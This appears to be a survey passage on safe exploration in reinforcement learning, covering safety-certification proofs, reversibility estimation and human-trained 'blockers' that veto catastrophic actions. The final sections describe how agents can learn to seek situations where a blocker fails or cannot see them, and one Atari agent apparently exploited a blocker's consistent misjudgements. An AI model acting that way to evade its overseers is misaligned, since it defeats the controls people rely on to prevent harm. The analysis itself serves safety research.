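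Step 2 is the most important part of the proof. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of being right at one time chosen in advance, but an agent that recalculates it after every measurement has another chance to be wrong each time. Murali and colleagues use an earlier result about processes that behave like a gambler's fortune. Someone who starts with one unit, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 16,000 chance of ever holding 16,000 units, even if they play forever. The proof constructs a fortune of this kind from the measurement errors in a cell, and the interval can be wrong only if that fortune reaches a given size.

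The proof then adds up the probabilities of failure over all cells, once for safety and once for reward. With 400 cells and $\delta=0.05$, each interval is allowed a 1 in 16,000 chance of failing, and the 800 chances add up to 5%. The number of cells appears only inside a logarithm, so covering all of them does not widen the intervals much. With the settings from a simulated grid of this size ($L=0.08$, $\lambda=1$, $\sigma=0.04$), $\beta$ is 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, because more data cannot remove the error that comes from averaging over different cells.

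Many applications replace the growing factor in the interval with a constant. Shinde and colleagues do this in practice and cite earlier experiments in which a constant was sufficient. However, a constant is not enough for a proof that covers an endless run. By the law of the iterated logarithm, if an agent keeps measuring the same cell, an interval of this type will with probability 1 miss the true value at some point. Not every miss makes an unsafe cell look safe, but the total risk is no longer guaranteed to be at most $\delta$.

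### What the proof takes for granted

The 5% covers only unlucky measurement noise, not mistaken assumptions. If the ground drops away more sharply than $L$ allows, the agent can certify a cell beyond the edge of a cliff even though all its measurements were accurate. If the wheels slip, it can leave the certified cells by accident. If a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that $L$ is too small, the upper bound on lifetime risk rises from 5% to 14.5%, even if every other assumption holds.

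Murali and colleagues also simulated a rover on real Martian terrain, using a 40-by-40 grid in which slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. Their agent entered no unsafe cells, while an older method entered one. They report that their agent certified 1,979 cells as safe, against 674 for the older method. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct safe cells.

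*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) relaxes the assumption of known transitions. The environment is deterministic, but the agent starts with only a rough model that lists several possible results for each action. It takes an action only if every listed result keeps it in a region that it can stay in safely. The lifetime risk is zero if the real result is always on the list, but otherwise the method guarantees nothing.

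Yang and colleagues also show why such methods need some form of smoothness. To enlarge its safe region, the agent has to shorten the list for some action outside the region, but it can collect data only inside. That data must therefore contain some information about actions outside. In the three-action example it contains none, because an agent that knows only which label stands for action 1 learns nothing about the other two from idling, so it has to idle forever.

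Even with smoothness, exploration eventually stops when the agent's data can no longer shorten the lists and its region can no longer grow. Some safe states may remain outside that region, and without further assumptions the agent can never safely find out which they are. It will probably also miss any safe region cut off from the one where it started.

### Learning which actions are reversible

Grinsztajn and colleagues tried to learn reversibility from experience, without a list of dangerous states or a model of the environment. They define the reversibility of an action as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to the state where the agent took it:

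$$\phi(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}P_{\pi}\left(\text{the agent returns to }s\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right).$$

An action's reversibility is hard to calculate, so *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) uses the order of events as a substitute. The method trains a neural network on pairs of observations from the same run to predict which came first. The paper gives the example of a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls and shatters is always on the table first and on the floor later, whereas a bouncing ball appears in both places in either order. An action's score is the estimated probability that the original state comes after the state the action leads to. It is close to 0 for an irreversible action and about 0.5 for one the agent often undoes.

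One of two proposed methods rejects any action whose score is below a threshold and has the agent draw another. The test used Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, with the maximum length of a run raised from 200 to 50,000 steps. According to Ferret, an agent that chose at random among the actions that passed the filter reached the full 50,000 steps with a threshold of 0.4. The longest runs by two standard learning agents were 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

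The result is impressive, but the filter had learned from 100,000 runs of a random agent. These lasted 20 steps on average, so nearly all must have ended in failure. An agent that must never fail could not have collected this data. The test is also short compared with a lifetime. By the rule of three, even ten perfect runs of 50,000 steps would not rule out a failure rate of six in a million per step. At that rate, the pole would almost certainly fall within a million steps.

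The threshold matters a great deal. In a grid where stepping on grass spoils it, Grinsztajn and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. Lower ones let the agent spoil grass, while one that was too high could keep it from reaching its goal. They also tested a random agent near a cliff, with wind that pushed it towards the edge on 20% of steps. It survived an average of 19 steps out of a possible 250 with no filter, 29 with a threshold of 0.2, 86 with 0.3 and 239 with 0.4.

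A threshold on the score does not limit risk. Suppose an action is fatal with probability $q$ and otherwise easy to undo. Its score is roughly $(1-q)/2$, so a threshold of 0.4 allows the action even if $q$ is as high as 20%, and an agent that keeps taking it will eventually die.

Irreversible actions are sometimes necessary. Ferret estimates that about half of the levels in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, cannot be solved without one. For this game, the researchers used their other method, which penalises actions that seem irreversible without forbidding them, and the agent solved nearly all of the levels.

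### What later work found

Xie and colleagues compared the penalty method with their own approach, in which a person labels some states as reversible or irreversible and a classifier learns from the labels. On their simulated object-handling tasks, agents trained this way needed far fewer resets than agents trained with the penalty method. The labels seem to have been worth the effort, although the agents still needed thousands of them.

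These agents still entered irreversible states. Xie and colleagues say this is inevitable when an agent explores an environment without knowing its dangers. Their agent asks for help when its classifier estimates a less than one-half probability that the current state is reversible, and by then the damage has usually happened. Without someone to reset the agent, the first irreversible state it entered would end the run. The classifier can also misclassify a new type of irreversible state as reversible, and the agent may then stay stuck for a long time without asking for help.

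They prove that if the classifier's error is at most $\delta$ in every state, the learned policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in total discounted reward, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards and $\epsilon$ is the extra penalty for irreversible states. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and a small $\epsilon$, this is about $20{,}000\,\delta$. The agent can never earn more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the classifier's error is below half a percentage point in every state, including those that no agent has visited.

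In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) make four criticisms of the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues. The network's output can reflect the habits of the agent that collected the data rather than facts about the environment. The network receives only pairs of events within a fixed time window, so it can miss a way back to an earlier state that takes longer than the window. The method also uses one threshold for every state and action, and the agent cannot undo a bad step.

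Their own agent keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, based on how often it has returned to that state within a set number of steps. If a result looks much worse than expected, the agent goes back to its previous state. In a simulated cliff walk, this cut the number of falls by more than 99.8%, and they found that the rollback was the critical component. But rollback is impossible after an irreversible action, because nothing can restore the previous state. The separate estimates don't help either, because the agent has to try an action before it can learn that there is no way back.

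### Blocking forbidden actions from outside

A designer can also leave the agent's learning alone and stop its forbidden actions before they take effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalised the agent for trying it. A neural network, the "blocker", then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

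The researchers chose a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Each was avoidable up to the last moment, so the person only had to notice that it was about to happen, whereas many real accidents become unavoidable well before they happen.

With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. But at a constant rate of 0.0001, the probability of at least one death is still 63% after 10,000 frames.

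Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but had no blocker never stopped causing them. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to the same kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues studied in deep Q-networks. A blocker that stays in place protects the agent even when the agent forgets.

The hazard with a blocker is the probability that the agent tries the forbidden action multiplied by the probability that the blocker then misses it. If the agent tries it on one step in 30 and the blocker misses one attempt in 1,000, the hazard is 1 in 30,000 per step, and the lifetime risk passes 50% after about 21,000 steps. This calculation assumes that the blocker's errors are random. In Road Runner, the agent found situations that the blocker consistently misjudged, and an agent that gains reward from these errors can return to such situations repeatedly.

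The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would require years of human oversight, because the blocker needs many examples to become reliable enough. The person must also react quickly enough to intervene, so the researchers slowed the games down during the first phase.

### How agents respond when something replaces their actions

A blocker changes what the agent learns because it sometimes replaces the action the agent chose with another. Langlois and Everitt (2021) call an MDP with such replacements a modified-action MDP. They show that some common learning algorithms ignore the replacements, while others learn to avoid those that reduce their reward.

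A small detail of the algorithm can cause the difference. Suppose an agent can go to either of two rooms. In the left room, the forbidden action seems to be worth 1, but a guard always replaces it with a safe action worth 0.2. In the right room, the agent can earn 0.5.

One possible Q-learning agent updates its estimate only for the action that took effect. It never learns about the forbidden action, so its estimate for that action stays at 1. It keeps going left, tries the forbidden action every time and earns 0.2. It also has no incentive to get around the guard, because its estimates don't account for the guard.

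Another agent updates its estimate for the action it chose. It learns that choosing the forbidden action earns only 0.2, so it goes right and stops trying the forbidden action. But if it discovers a third room where the guard cannot see it, it has a reason to go there. The penalty that Saunders and colleagues used also applies to the chosen action, so it can teach an agent either to stop trying forbidden actions or to look for places where the blocker fails.

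Neither response is safe in every situation. An agent that ignores the guard will not learn to evade it, but will keep attempting the forbidden action for as long as it runs. If the guard misses one attempt in 1,000, the agent has a 63% chance of taking the forbidden action within 1,000 visits to the left room.
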